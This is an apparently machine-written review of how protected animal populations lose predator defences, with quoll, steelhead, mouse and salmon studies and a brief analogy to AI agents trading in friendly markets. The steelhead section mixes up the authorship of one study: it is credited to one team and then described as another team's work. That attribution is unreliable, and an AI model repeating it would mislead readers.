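It is also not known whether the lessons will help the birds after release. By 2021 the full song that the zoo birds were learning had disappeared from the wild, and the tutored birds are now its only remaining source. Wild males sing a version with half as many syllables. Wild females may have come to prefer this shorter version, but Appleby and colleagues did not test this.

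### Skills with an age limit

Male honeyeaters fix their adult song within nine months of hatching, according to *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*. An untutored zoo male that joined wild singers after that age would probably hear the right song too late to learn it. Biologists call such a window a sensitive period, during which an animal readily learns a particular skill. Afterwards, the same experience has less effect or none.

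Black rats in Israeli pine plantations live by stripping pine cones to reach the seeds, and pups learn the technique from their mothers. In experiments, adult rats that watched skilled rats did not learn it. Arbon and colleagues also report that black-footed ferrets learn hunting from others more effectively as pups than when they are older.

The Arizona parrots may also have had a sensitive period. One wild-caught male, captive since 1956, was at least 34 years old when the team released him in 1989. He immediately joined a wild flock and migrated with it to central Arizona and back. He then began to lag behind, and a raptor killed him. Four other wild-caught parrots had entered captivity as juveniles, only about four years before their release. Within three weeks, predators had killed three of them and the team had recaptured the fourth, which was starving. Five birds are too few to prove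 much, but a parrot's age at capture seems to have mattered more than its time in captivity.

Snyder and colleagues suspected a critical age among the parent-reared birds too, because those older than 20 months at release all did badly. But the older birds had lived in cages for longer, and habits formed there could explain the result even if there was no critical age.

Animals can still learn some skills as they age. Parrots can add new sounds to their calls throughout life. In the study *Captive Asian short-clawed otters (Aonyx cinereus) learn to exploit unfamiliar natural prey*, otters learned from their companions to approach the new prey, but worked out mostly by themselves how to get at the meat. Researchers therefore have to establish any age limit separately for each skill and species.

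### What animals recognise without experience

Some predator recognition needs no experience. On some Australian islands, tammar wallabies have lived for generations with other kinds of predators but no mammalian ones, yet they still respond to mammalian predators they have never met. Wallabies on islands with no predators of any kind lost this ability. Carthey and Blumstein take this as support for the multipredator hypothesis.

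Prey may also react to features that many predators share, such as large forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous smell of digested meat. In other cases, an animal inherits only a readiness to learn. Rhesus monkeys soon learn to fear snakes if they see other monkeys react to them with alarm, but they do not learn to fear flowers in the same way. A captive-bred monkey could have this readiness and still not fear snakes, because it has never seen another monkey frightened by one.

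Animals may recognise a predator even if their species did not evolve with it. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, a meta-analysis of 94 responses to predator cues, found that Australian mammals consistently treat foxes as a threat, possibly because they have lived with dingoes for thousands of years. Foxes arrived more than 150 years ago, so the mammals have also had time to learn about foxes or adapt to them.

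Recognition only gets an animal past level 1. Foxes and cats have still caused most of the extinctions and declines among Australia's native mammals.

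## Defences that protected populations lose over generations

The released tamarins' offspring became capable forest animals, so the species had apparently kept enough of its inherited abilities in captivity. But protection over many generations can change what animals inherit, and then growing up in the wild may not be enough to make them capable.

One way protected populations can lose defences is through relaxed selection, in which a trait no longer brings the benefit it used to. In a cage without predators, for example, careless mice may leave as many young as wary ones. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews cases of relaxed selection.

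Active selection for captivity has a stronger effect, because wary mice then leave fewer young than careless ones. Wary mice may be too nervous to mate near people, or may lose food to bolder cage mates. Keepers can unintentionally strengthen this selection by breeding from the animals that are easiest to handle.

Chance also changes small populations. The founders may happen to be tamer than average, and gene variants can later spread or vanish by luck (genetic drift). Relatives also end up mating, and this inbreeding weakens their young.

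All of these can make a protected population less wary than its wild relatives, but they work at very different speeds.

### When an unused defence fades

Lahti and colleagues expect a useless trait to fade slowly if it puts the animal at no disadvantage. Mutations that damage the trait accumulate because selection no longer removes them. In trembling aspens, for example, which can spread by cloning instead of by seed, sexual fitness falls by 0.0001 to 0.001 a year, so a clone would take at least 500 years to lose half of it.

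A trait with drawbacks should disappear much sooner. Some drawbacks are present in every environment, but the trait's benefits used to outweigh them. For example, some mosquitoes resist insecticide because of an altered enzyme that works less well in their nervous system, so they do worse than ordinary mosquitoes where nobody sprays. Other drawbacks arise only in the new environment. Sticklebacks that move from the sea into lakes meet fewer predatory fish, so they need their bony armour less, and growing it slows their development in fresh water but not in salt water.

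Wariness takes time that an animal could spend feeding. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* found that domesticated herbivores lost their antipredator traits faster than domesticated carnivores and omnivores, even after allowing for differences in generation time. Herbivores need many hours to get enough nutrition from poor food, so needless caution may be especially harmful to them.

Behaviour sometimes outlasts bodily defences. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years and have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. A squirrel that never meets a snake never performs the behaviour, so keeping it does the squirrel little harm. The nerves and hormones behind the behaviour may also be used in feeding or mating, in which case selection for those activities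 would preserve the defence too. Lahti and colleagues consider this likely, but as of 2009 nobody had shown it directly in a natural population.

Selection had contributed to the loss of traits in most of the studies that looked for it. Hall and Colegrave, in *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, tested the idea with bacteria that no longer needed to swim. The ability decayed at different rates in different environments, which makes sense if keeping it reduced the bacteria's fitness more in some environments than in others.

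### The breeder's equation

A simple formula from animal breeding gives the change that selection should produce in one generation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is a trait's average among the animals that breed minus its average across their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

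In an invented example, the animals in a captive population flee when a person comes within 20 m, on average, and the heritability of this distance is 0.3. The animals that breed let a person come 2 m closer than average, so S is −2 m. Then R = 0.3 × (−2 m) = −0.6 m. If nothing else changes, the average flight distance falls to 19.4 m after one generation and to 14 m after ten.

Real populations rarely change at such a steady rate. In *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, large populations of fruit flies became 3.33 times as fit under captive conditions over 87 generations, but they made about a quarter of the eventual gain within six generations and half within 15. Even a short stay in a breeding programme may therefore do a large part of the damage.

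If tame and wary animals breed equally well, S is zero and the equation predicts no change in average wariness. Variation among animals may still grow, because selection no longer removes unusually careless ones. Mutation and drift can also change the average, but mutation usually does so slowly, and drift has little effect in a large population. If a large population loses a defence within a dozen generations, the likely explanation is that the defence took time or energy away from breeding, or that captivity selected against it in some other way.

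A similar distinction applies to AI agents. When a developer chooses between versions of an agent by their results in a friendly market, a version's suspicion of counterparties may not affect the choice, or it may count against that version if suspicious agents close fewer deals.

The response is also zero if heritability is zero, however strong the selection. This may help explain why Père David's deer still groom themselves in a way that removes ticks, after about 800 years of captive breeding with few or no ticks. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* points out that all living members of the species descend from 18 animals. There may have been too little genetic variation left for the behaviour to be lost through evolution.

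### Telling inheritance from learning

A tame animal in a reserve may have inherited its tameness, or it may never have had reason to be afraid. To find out which, researchers can run a common-garden experiment, raising young from protected and unprotected populations under the same conditions. If the young still differ, their own upbringing cannot explain the difference.

Differences in antipredator behaviour between populations can come from their surroundings or from genetic change. When researchers raised guppies from dangerous and safe streams in the laboratory, they found that some differences came largely from the fishes' surroundings. The review *How to behave when marooned* attributes the greater boldness of house mice from Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, to genetic change, because it appeared in laboratory-bred young in a common-garden test.

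Individual moose that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more watchful, much as the Yellowstone elk did, so they had not lost the ability to be vigilant.

Animals raised in a common garden can still differ for reasons other than their genes. A mother can affect her young through the womb, the egg or her milk, so a frightened or hungry mother may produce different offspring from a calm or well-fed one. To help detect this, researchers use reciprocal crosses, pairing protected mothers with unprotected fathers and unprotected mothers with protected fathers. Both sets of young have the same mixture of ancestry, so a difference between them suggests that it matters which parent came from the protected population.

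### Mice in cages

In *Effects of Captivity on Response to a Novel Environment*, McPhee (2003) recorded how oldfield mice explored an unfamiliar arena. The mice came from four populations collected in Florida's Ocala National Forest. One was wild-caught, and the others had spent 2, 14 and 35 generations in captivity. The 35-generation mice behaved differently from the others. A captive upbringing alone cannot explain this, since the 2- and 14-generation mice had also grown up in captivity.

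But there was only one population for each length of captivity. If the founders of the oldest colony were unusual by chance, their descendants would differ from the other populations no matter how long they had been in captivity. In *Morphological Change in Wild and Captive Oldfield Mice Peromyscus polionotus subgriseus*, a related study of the animals' bodies, McPhee (2004) attributed the changes to both relaxed selection and such founder effects.

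Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013), in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, dealt with this problem by starting six populations of a related species from the same 20 wild-caught mice. They bred two populations more or less at random and two to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible. They bred the last two from the mice that spent the least time gnawing the cage bars or doing repeated backflips off the cage top. They expected these calmer mice to be better adapted to captivity.

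Instead, mice that flipped more also reproduced better. In the populations where nobody selected against flipping, it increased greatly over 18 generations, while more pairs bred, and they bred sooner. In the two populations selected for calmness, flipping almost vanished within five generations, but the mice reproduced much less successfully. One of these populations died out when its last two pairs produced no litters.

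In every population, litters also became smaller, fewer pups survived, and the young weighed less at weaning. To test whether inbreeding was responsible, Lacy and colleagues crossed the two randomly bred populations with each other, and the two diverse populations with each other. Separate populations tend to accumulate different harmful gene variants, so crossing them should undo the effects of inbreeding. Litter size, survival and weight recovered. The flipping and faster breeding persisted, which is good evidence that the mice had adapted to captivity.

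These tests show that captivity can select quickly for behaviour that nobody chose, even when a breeding plan aims to prevent genetic change. They do not show that the mice had become easier to catch, because none of them involved a predator. Similar selection has happened at a hatchery for delta smelt, a small Californian fish. Its staff choose pairs carefully and add wild fish, but *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* reports that fish with more hatchery ancestry still reproduce better there.

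### Steelhead trout and one generation in a hatchery

Steelhead are rainbow trout that migrate to the sea and return to rivers to spawn. Hatcheries raise the young through their first year, when many wild fish die, and then release them. Researchers can identify parents from DNA, so they can count how many offspring each returning fish leaves.

In the Hood River in Oregon, hatchery fish with two wild parents had 15% less lifetime reproductive success than wild fish, according to *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026). These fish could have inherited a disadvantage or merely had a poor start in life, so Araki, Cooper and Blouin also looked at hatchery fish with one wild parent and one hatchery parent. Both groups had grown up in the hatchery, but having a hatchery parent reduced reproductive success by a further 45%,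 according to a news report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Are hatcheries killing endangered fish?* If the two losses multiply, fish with one hatchery parent had about 47% of the reproductive success of wild fish (0.85 × 0.55).

*Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)* (2016) found an even larger effect of parentage in Washington's Wenatchee River, using DNA from 6,200 potential parents and 5,497 young.

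| River | Parents of the hatchery fish | Reproductive success compared with wild fish |
|---|---|---|
| Hood | Both wild | 85% |
| Hood | One wild, one hatchery | about 47% |
| Wenatchee | Both wild (females only) | equal or better |
| Wenatchee | Both hatchery | under 20% |

The hatchery-raised Wenatchee females with wild parents did as well as wild fish. Their upbringing did them no measurable harm, so the damage seems to have come from ancestry.

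Relaxed selection is too slow to explain such a loss after one generation. In 2012 Christie and others reported that first-generation Hood River hatchery fish had nearly twice the reproductive success of wild fish when both bred in captivity. The same kind of fish did worse than wild ones in the river, as expected if the hatchery had selected for traits that are a handicap elsewhere.

Fast growth may be one such trait. In *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster*, the young of hatchery fish outgrew the young of wild fish in the hatchery but survived less well under wild conditions. If the same genes caused both results, the families that grew fastest in the hatchery should have survived worst outside it. Faster-growing families did tend to survive less well, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

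Christie and colleagues used reciprocal crosses to test whether the hatchery's effects pass to the next generation. They caught returning adults in another Oregon river, the Siletz, and made 15 sets of crosses. In each set, they mated a hatchery female and a wild female with a hatchery male and a wild male, in all four combinations. They raised the young under identical conditions and measured gene activity in 120 of them. Activity differed in 385 genes between fish with two hatchery parents and fish with two wild parents, but in only five genes between the two kinds of mixed-parentage fish.

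Fish with one hatchery parent fell about halfway between the other two groups, and it hardly mattered whether that parent was the mother or the father. It should have mattered if hatchery mothers had altered their young through the egg, so differences in the parents' condition are an unlikely explanation.

Christie and colleagues could not rule out that the young fish had inherited epigenetic marks, chemical changes that alter how active a gene is without changing its DNA sequence. Such marks might fade after a few generations in the wild, whereas lost gene variants would not come back by themselves. The experiment also measured gene activity in very young fish. Many of the affected genes are involved in growth, metabolism and immunity, but the experiment does not show which of them, if any, make a fish worse at surviving in a river.

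Fish may also adapt to captivity faster than most animals. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs, so a hatchery can lose most of a generation's young to very strong selection and still have plenty to release. Condors and rhinoceroses, which have one offspring at a time, cannot change as quickly.

### Northern quolls on a safe island

In 2003 the Northern Territory's government moved 45 northern quolls to Astell Island to protect them from poisonous cane toads, which were spreading across northern Australia and killing quolls that tried to eat them. The island had no toads, dingoes or cats, and the quoll population there later lost its response to dingoes.

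In 2015 researchers collected 29 of the island's quolls to release in Kakadu National Park on the mainland. They taught 22 of them to avoid toads and gave the other seven no toad training (Jolly, Kelly and colleagues, 2018, *Out of the frying pan*). Toads killed almost all of those seven within three days. The toad-trained quolls lived longer, and some mated, but dingoes killed many of them even though all 29 had received some basic training against predators.

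The deaths alone did not prove that the island quolls had lost a defence. Dingoes had killed many quolls in Kakadu before, and they may hunt more effectively where fires have damaged the vegetation. The release also included no mainland quolls for comparison.

In *The perils of paradise*, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018) used a feeding test to compare island and mainland quolls. To reach food, a quoll had to put its snout through a hole in a box, and some of the holes smelled of dingo or cat. Wild-caught mainland quolls avoided those holes, but island quolls did not.

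The researchers then tested captive-born young from both groups. None had lived on the island or among predators, yet mainland young avoided the smells and island young ignored them. Mainland quolls evidently do not need to meet a dingo to be wary of its scent, and the island quolls had lost that wariness within 13 generations.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the difference is inherited. Quoll mothers carry their young in a pouch and care for them during their first months, and might influence them in ways that a common garden does not remove. Reciprocal crosses between island and mainland quolls would be a better test. The comparison also included only one island population, so something unusual in its history could explain part of the difference.

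Chance is unlikely to account for all of it. If wariness depends on many genes, the average wariness of 45 randomly chosen founders should typically lie within about 0.15 standard deviations of their source population's average (1/√45 ≈ 0.15). Genetic drift should have had little effect afterwards, because the population grew so fast. *Demographic evaluation of translocating the threatened northern quoll to two Australian islands* estimates that Astell had 3,640 females by 2006.

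The breeder's equation shows roughly how strong the selection must have been. Suppose, for illustration, that wariness has a heritability of 0.3 and fell by two standard deviations in 13 generations. The quolls that bred would have had to be about half a standard deviation less wary than average in every generation (2 ÷ 13 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.51). The absence of predators alone would not produce such intense selection.

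Jolly and Phillips, in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens and its effects on endangered species*, think crowding made the quolls less wary. Without predators, the quolls multiplied until they outgrew their food supply, and a quoll that hesitated before feeding lost out to bolder ones. The data fit this explanation: survival and body condition fell after the population peaked, and by 2014 the number of females had dropped to 2,193. But nobody measured whether bold quolls left more young, and Jolly and Phillips present the trade-off between wariness and competitiveness as a hypothesis.

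LeBas, Rodger and colleagues propose another source of selection in *The best of both worlds*. Research on farm animals suggests that fearful animals tend, for genetic reasons, to have fewer young. Predators normally offset this disadvantage by killing fearless animals. Once the predators are gone, fearless animals should take over, even where there is enough food for all.

If competition for food drives the loss of defences, managers could slow it by feeding the animals or keeping their numbers down, as Jolly and Phillips suggest. Those measures would help less if the loss happens simply because fearless animals have more young.

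### Whether some predators preserve defences against others

The quolls on Astell Island lost all their major predators at once. Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis implies that they might have stayed wary of dingoes if they had still faced some other predator.

Most prey have several predators. A wallaby that watches only for eagles or only for dingoes will soon die, so the survivors are mostly animals that respond to both. According to the hypothesis, selection links these responses genetically over time, so a population cannot easily lose one while it still needs the other. Carthey and Blumstein acknowledge that this genetic link is an assumption. The hypothesis predicts that prey defences will change little after the loss of one predator but quickly after the loss of all of them.

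Tammar wallabies fit the prediction well, since only those on islands without any predators lost their response to mammalian predators. Blumstein told Olena, in *After Relocation, an Endangered Species Stops Avoiding Predator Scents*, that the quoll study shows "pretty convincingly" what the complete loss of predators does. The study supports only half of the prediction, though. To test the other half, researchers would need to see whether quolls keep their fear of dingoes on an island that has, say, owls but no dingoes.

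*What Need for Speed?* reports that lizards on Greek islands sprint fastest where there are cats or martens, slowest where there are no predators, and at intermediate speeds where there are only other kinds of predators. Other predators therefore seem to preserve some, but not all, of the defence against mammals. A more specialised skill, such as recognising a particular predator's smell, may be easier to lose than sprinting, which is useful against almost anything that chases lizards.

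Some evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for an estimated three million years and no longer recognise them as dangerous, although foxes and eagles still hunt the squirrels. Other predators may therefore delay the loss of a defence without preventing it. On islets off Menorca, three populations of a native lizard live under different levels of predation, and all three ignored the scent of snakes. *From tameness to wariness* acknowledges that these lizards may never have recognised snakes by scent, in which case they had no such defence to lose.

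Defences can also persist for reasons unrelated to other predators. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* discusses a rival idea, that a defence left by strong past predation lasts as long as it does little harm to the animal's survival or reproduction. Pit vipers still defend themselves on Brazilian islands that the sea cut off 11,000 years ago. Something may still hunt them, their defence may do them little harm, or 11,000 years may be too short a time to lose it.

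Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis predicts that prey that have lost every predator will quickly lose their defences, while the rival idea predicts that they will keep defences that barely reduce their fitness. The quolls' rapid change seems to support Blumstein, but the rival idea can also explain it if crowding made wariness more harmful to fitness. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to measure how much a defence reduces fitness, which few have done.

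Animals do not always lose a defence quickly, even when it has become a disadvantage. On the Galápagos, small ground finches kept fleeing needlessly for several generations after conservationists removed the islands' introduced predators. Kiyoko Gotanda, the University of Cambridge zoologist who studied them, warns that needless fleeing takes time and energy away from feeding and breeding.

The time since predators disappeared is a poor guide to which defences an animal has kept. Quolls lost their recognition of dingoes after 13 years without them, while Californian squirrels still recognise rattlesnakes after 70,000 years without them. Carthey and Blumstein expect prey to keep their defences after a short absence, to need some experience to reactivate them after a medium one, and to lose them after a long one. They concede that nobody can say in general how long "medium" is.

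## Training and predator exposure before release

If captive animals die because they never learned to avoid predators, the obvious remedy is to teach them before release. The results of such training bear on the strongest claim about sheltered AI agents, that nobody can prepare them in advance. Some training has improved animals' survival and some has had no measurable effect, and the method seems to matter a good deal.

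### How predator conditioning works

Most antipredator training uses classical conditioning, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food. A trainer pairs a predator cue, such as a stuffed fox or the smell of a pike, with something that already frightens the animal, perhaps an alarm call or a chase. After a few pairings, the cue alone should frighten the animal.

To test the training, the trainer presents the cue alone and records whether the animal now hides, flees or keeps watch more than untrained animals do. The trainer then releases the trained animals and, ideally, frees untrained ones at the same time and place and tracks both groups to see which survives longer.

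Conditioning teaches an animal to fear a predator but does not teach it how to escape. Griffin and colleagues explain that an animal that expects something bad uses defences it already has, such as freezing or running. If those defences work against the predator, learning to recognise it may be enough. If the population has lost those defences, a trainer would have to build new behaviour by rewarding it piece by piece, as circus trainers do, which Griffin and colleagues consider impractical. They therefore expected training to work better on animals that had grown up without predators than on animals whose ancestors had also lived without them.

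Animals can learn to fear predators very quickly. European minnows are born fearing a substance that leaks from the skin of injured minnows. After experimenters paired this substance with the smell of pike, the minnows feared the smell too. In most controlled experiments, one or two pairings were enough. This makes sense, since few minnows would survive a dozen encounters with a pike.

Animals can also learn to fear the wrong thing. European blackbirds that saw other blackbirds mob a model of a harmless Australian honeyeater began to mob it too. During training, an animal might learn to fear anything on four legs, or just the corner of the pen where a stuffed fox appears. Griffin and colleagues advise trainers to use several models of the same predator in different postures, and to move them between sessions.

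### From the pen to the wild

Trainers usually find out whether training changes an animal's behaviour, but much less often whether it helps the animal live longer. In 2000 Griffin and colleagues knew of only two experiments that had measured survival after release. Training improved survival in masked bobwhites, a kind of quail, but made no difference in Siberian polecats. Yet in captivity, the polecats had taken refuge in their burrows sooner once trainers had shown them a model badger while shooting elastic bands at them.

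A later experiment with greater bilbies, burrowing Australian marsupials that weigh up to 2.5 kg, had a different problem. Too few animals died to show whether the training saved lives. According to Arid Recovery, which runs a fenced reserve in South Australia, trainers frightened bilbies with a fake cat and the scent of real ones. When people later disturbed the bilbies' burrows and added cat scent, the trained animals moved to new burrows, while the untrained ones tended to come back. The bilbies were then moved to an area with feral cats, where only one trained and one untrained animal died in six months.

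Houbara bustards in Saudi Arabia provide more direct evidence. *Helping reintroduced houbara bustards avoid predation* (van Heezik, Seddon and Maloney, 1999) describes leading a hand-reared fox on a leash into the cages of captive-bred birds. The 12 sessions lasted between 40 seconds and 15 minutes, and the fox wore a muzzle for eight of them. Other birds met a model fox that lunged at them.

| Training | Trained birds killed by predators | Untrained birds killed by predators |
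|---|---|---|
| Live fox | 44% of 18 | 83% of 18 |
| Model fox | 53% of 15 | 36% of 11 |

Training with a live fox seems to have helped, but training with a model fox does not seem to have. However, the two groups of untrained birds fared very differently, which suggests that some releases were much more dangerous than others, or that chance played a large part in such small groups. The birds trained with a live fox died more often than the untrained birds in the model-fox trial. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that training with a live fox is better than no training, and weaker evidence that it is better than training with a model.

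The fox seriously injured three bustards during training, and one of them died. The trainers then moved the birds to larger cages and tightened the fox's muzzle.

Predator training also helped prairie dogs, which are social ground squirrels. In *Effects of predator training on behavior and post-release survival*, Shier and Owings (2006) trained randomly chosen captive-born juveniles with ferrets, hawks and rattlesnakes. A year after release in New Mexico, more trained animals than untrained ones were alive. Only the hawk had made them flee during training, so a trainer who looked only at fleeing would have thought that the ferret and rattlesnake lessons had failed.

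Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, then compared juveniles trained with and without an experienced adult. Those trained with an adult survived better after release, and about as well as juveniles raised in the wild. Like the captive parrots and honeyeaters, these animals had lacked skilled elders as well as danger, but in this case people could provide both.

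The evidence for birds is thinner. Madden and colleagues cite experiments in which training improved the survival of red-legged and chukar partridges. Conservation Evidence's *Use ‘anti-predator training’ to improve survival after release* (2013) found only two relevant bird studies and rated the method's effectiveness as unknown. One was the bustard trial, and the other concerned a project that released cheer pheasants in Pakistan. The pheasants nested on the ground and showed little fear, and foxes ate all 17 released in 1981. From 1982, workers drove the birds in the release enclosures up into trees at dusk, and 10–15% of 305 birds released later in the decade survived at least a year. Survival seems to have improved, but the project had no untrained birds in those later years for comparison.

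The ʻalalā releases in Hawaii have the same weakness, because the project trains every candidate for release and nobody knows how untrained birds would have done. Only five of the 30 trained crows were still alive in 2021, so they were evidently very vulnerable, but untrained birds might have died sooner. Teaching the birds about hawks also could not make up for the lack of a wild flock.

### Two experiments with salmon

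*Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon* (Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen, 2025) describes two experiments that give some idea of why results vary so much. Both took place at a Finnish research station and used captive-reared Atlantic salmon and wild-caught northern pike, which prey on salmon.

One experiment used 144 two-year-old salmon. To train a group, the researchers ran water from a pike tank into the group's channel. After five minutes they added a mesh bag of freshly killed salmon, whose punctured skin released alarm chemicals, and removed it five minutes later. They repeated the procedure 17 hours later. Untrained groups received only clean water.

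The researchers then put six salmon in each outdoor stream. A mesh barrier divided each stream in two, with holes large enough for salmon but too small for pike. A day later they added a free-swimming pike, a caged pike or an empty cage to one half, and tracked the salmon for 22 hours.

Untrained salmon already feared pike. When a pike arrived, salmon activity fell by 90% if the pike was caged and by almost 99% if it was free, and training made no difference to either drop. Trained and untrained fish both spent about 87% less time in a free pike's half of the stream. When the pike was caged, untrained fish spent 77% less time in its half, but trained fish spent only 23% less, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If anything, training made the fish less careful. The free pike ate only five of the 54 salmon they could reach, too few for the experiment to compare survival.

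The other experiment used one-year-old salmon and more intensive training. The researchers lowered a cage holding a live pike and four dead salmon into the fish's rearing tank for ten minutes, three times at 24-hour intervals. They then released eight groups of 80 fish, four trained and four untrained, into streams with four pike each and left them for a week.

This time the pike ate plenty of salmon, 161 of about 470 in the six analysable streams. At any given time, a trained fish had a 38% lower risk of death than an untrained one. Klemme and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 59%. The estimate depends on three trained groups and three untrained ones, so one unusual stream could have shifted it considerably.

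Half the fish had an eye parasite, common in hatcheries, that causes cataracts. Some were hybrids of two salmon populations, a cross that managers use to counter inbreeding. Klemme and colleagues wondered whether disease or mixed ancestry would impair learning, but found no sign that either changed the benefit of training.

The researchers think the trained fish survived better because they kept away from the pike. The trained fish were an estimated 45% less likely to enter the pike's section, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference. So it is unclear what the fish had learned to do.

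Klemme and colleagues suggest several reasons why training helped only in the experiment with younger fish:

- **Cues:** the younger fish met a live pike in slow-moving water, so they probably received a stronger smell as well as the sight of it. They also had three lessons instead of two.
- **Space:** the older fish trained in much smaller compartments, where they could keep still but could hardly swim away. They may have learned to do the same in the stream.
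- **Habituation:** older salmon face less danger from predators and may get used to a predator's smell faster.
- **Age:** the older fish had recently become smolts, the stage at which young salmon prepare for the sea. This transformation takes energy, and may leave less for learning.
- **The test itself:** the streams had different layouts and different numbers of pike.

The experiments differed in all of these ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Age would be the most inconvenient explanation for hatcheries, because they commonly release salmon as smolts.

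Klemme and colleagues found only four earlier studies that had tested the survival of trained fish in natural or semi-natural conditions. Training improved survival in two and made no difference in the other two. Many more studies have examined how fish learn about predators in the laboratory.

### What pooled studies add

According to Klemme and colleagues, meta-analyses by Tetzlaff and colleagues (2019) and by Zhu and colleagues both found that antipredator training improves survival on average. The meta-analyses cover animals as different as invertebrates and mammals, but include few studies. The average result is encouraging but doesn't help much in choosing a method, because "training" includes exposure to either a live fox on a leash or a stuffed one.

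More studies have compared soft release with hard release, in which animals go straight into the wild. *What is better for animal conservation translocation programs* (Resende, Viana-Junior and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 comparisons from 17 studies and found that soft release did better by 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.76. A difference in standard deviations is not a percentage improvement, although the paper describes this one as roughly 40% better.

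The average is also a poor guide to survival, because only nine comparisons measured it. Those nine showed no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate benefit. About half of the comparisons measured movement and counted staying near the release site as success, and on that measure soft release had a clear advantage of 0.78 standard deviations. Reptiles accounted for much of the overall effect, and the effect for birds was close to zero.

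Staying near the release site may well help an animal, because wandering exposes it to predators, hunters and traffic. But an animal can also die there, and Resende and colleagues themselves doubt that movement is the best measure of success. Among the large carnivores that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, soft release was associated with much better survival. But this comparison was between projects, and those that could afford soft release may also have done other things better.

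Soft release usually costs much more per animal than releasing animals unprepared, so a programme might be able to breed and free more unprepared animals with the same money. Resende and colleagues call for studies that compare the two approaches.

Some preparation works without teaching animals about predators. In France, European hamsters from a long-running breeding programme tend to attack predators instead of hiding from them. Fleitz, Enstipp and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the success of reinforcement programs*, tested captive-bred females with a stuffed fox that an experimenter moved on a rod. Some of the hamsters then spent two weeks in a predator-proof field enclosure, where they could dig burrows and forage, while others stayed in their cages. The ten hamsters that returned from the field in time for a second test attacked the fox 3.9 times on average, down from 9.6 in the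 first, and spent more time hiding. The 12 caged hamsters did not change significantly.

The animals in the field group happened to be bolder at the start, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a repeat test, which may explain part of the change. Fleitz and colleagues also did not test survival. Still, animals plausibly become more cautious when they first encounter weather, strange noises and other animals.

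Madden and colleagues report that reared pheasants given raised perches early in life are later more likely to roost off the ground, where fewer predators reach them. Birds that grew up on a more varied diet spent more time watching for danger and survived better.

### Why training can fail

Stuffed animals on wheels, rubber bands and water pistols are poor imitations of a hunting predator, and Moseby and colleagues doubt that they produce the kind of fear an animal feels when it narrowly escapes a real one. The behaviour of the caged hamsters supports this view. The fox model repeatedly attacked and touched them, which in the wild would have meant death, but they behaved much the same the next time.

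Griffin and colleagues recommended model predators over live ones in 2000, because live predators can injure the animals or spread disease, raise ethical objections, and are harder for a trainer to control. These drawbacks are real, as the injured bustards show, but the few survival results since then tend to favour live predators.

An animal that repeatedly meets a predator cue without coming to harm may learn that the predator is harmless and habituate, or gradually stop responding. This could be why the older trained salmon failed to avoid the caged pike. Although too few lessons may not take hold, Griffin and colleagues suggest keeping them few and varying how the predator appears.

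Animals also forget their training. In some experiments they still responded to a learned danger two or three months later. The polecats no longer responded after 30 days, and rufous hare-wallabies, small Australian marsupials, had stopped by eight months. The hamsters still had most of their new caution after a month, but some of it had begun to fade. Surviving an encounter with a predator after release may refresh an animal's training. Even so, Fleitz and colleagues advise releasing hamsters as soon as possible after their time in the enclosure.

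Training in a small pen can teach an animal to flee only a short distance, because it has no room to run farther. After release, this habit is more dangerous with predators that give chase than with ambush predators, which typically give up once the prey has seen them.

Lastly, animals may face different dangers after release from the ones they were trained to avoid. Researchers taught quolls to avoid toads, but dingoes later killed many of them. It is even harder to prepare animals for predators that are new to their species, because a marsupial that learns to recognise a cat may still have no effective way of escaping it. In a 2015 review by Moseby and colleagues, every study that found better survival among trained captive-bred animals involved native predators.

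### Living with real predators

Moseby and colleagues therefore proposed that instead of training individual animals in cages, managers let a whole protected population live with a small number of real predators before releasing any of its members.

Managers would start with an island or fenced reserve where the threatened species is plentiful, and leave neighbouring areas free of predators as insurance. They would put one sterilised predator into the chosen area, fitted with a radio collar so that they could find and remove it. They would monitor the prey population closely and test how each generation responds to predator scents, sounds and models. If the prey coped, they would gradually add predators until there were as many as outside. Finally, they would release exposed and unexposed animals in the same places and compare their survival.

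Moseby and colleagues expect living alongside predators to work better than training in captivity, partly because the encounters are real and continue for years, so young animals can learn from older ones. Predators would also select for whatever traits keep prey alive, including ones people would not have thought to measure. The multipredator hypothesis gives another reason for optimism, since it implies that wariness of one predator may help preserve wariness of others.

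Deciding how many deaths to accept is difficult. The more animals the predators kill, the more the survivors are likely to differ from the original population, but heavy losses can push a threatened species closer to extinction. Moseby and colleagues say managers should set a stopping point in advance, based on the population's size and growth rate and how easily they can remove the predator.

*Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) reports the first experimental test of the idea, with bilbies at the Arid Recovery reserve. One population lived for two years in a 26 km² paddock with feral cats, at no more than about one cat per 3 km². Another lived in a paddock that had been free of cats and foxes since 1998.

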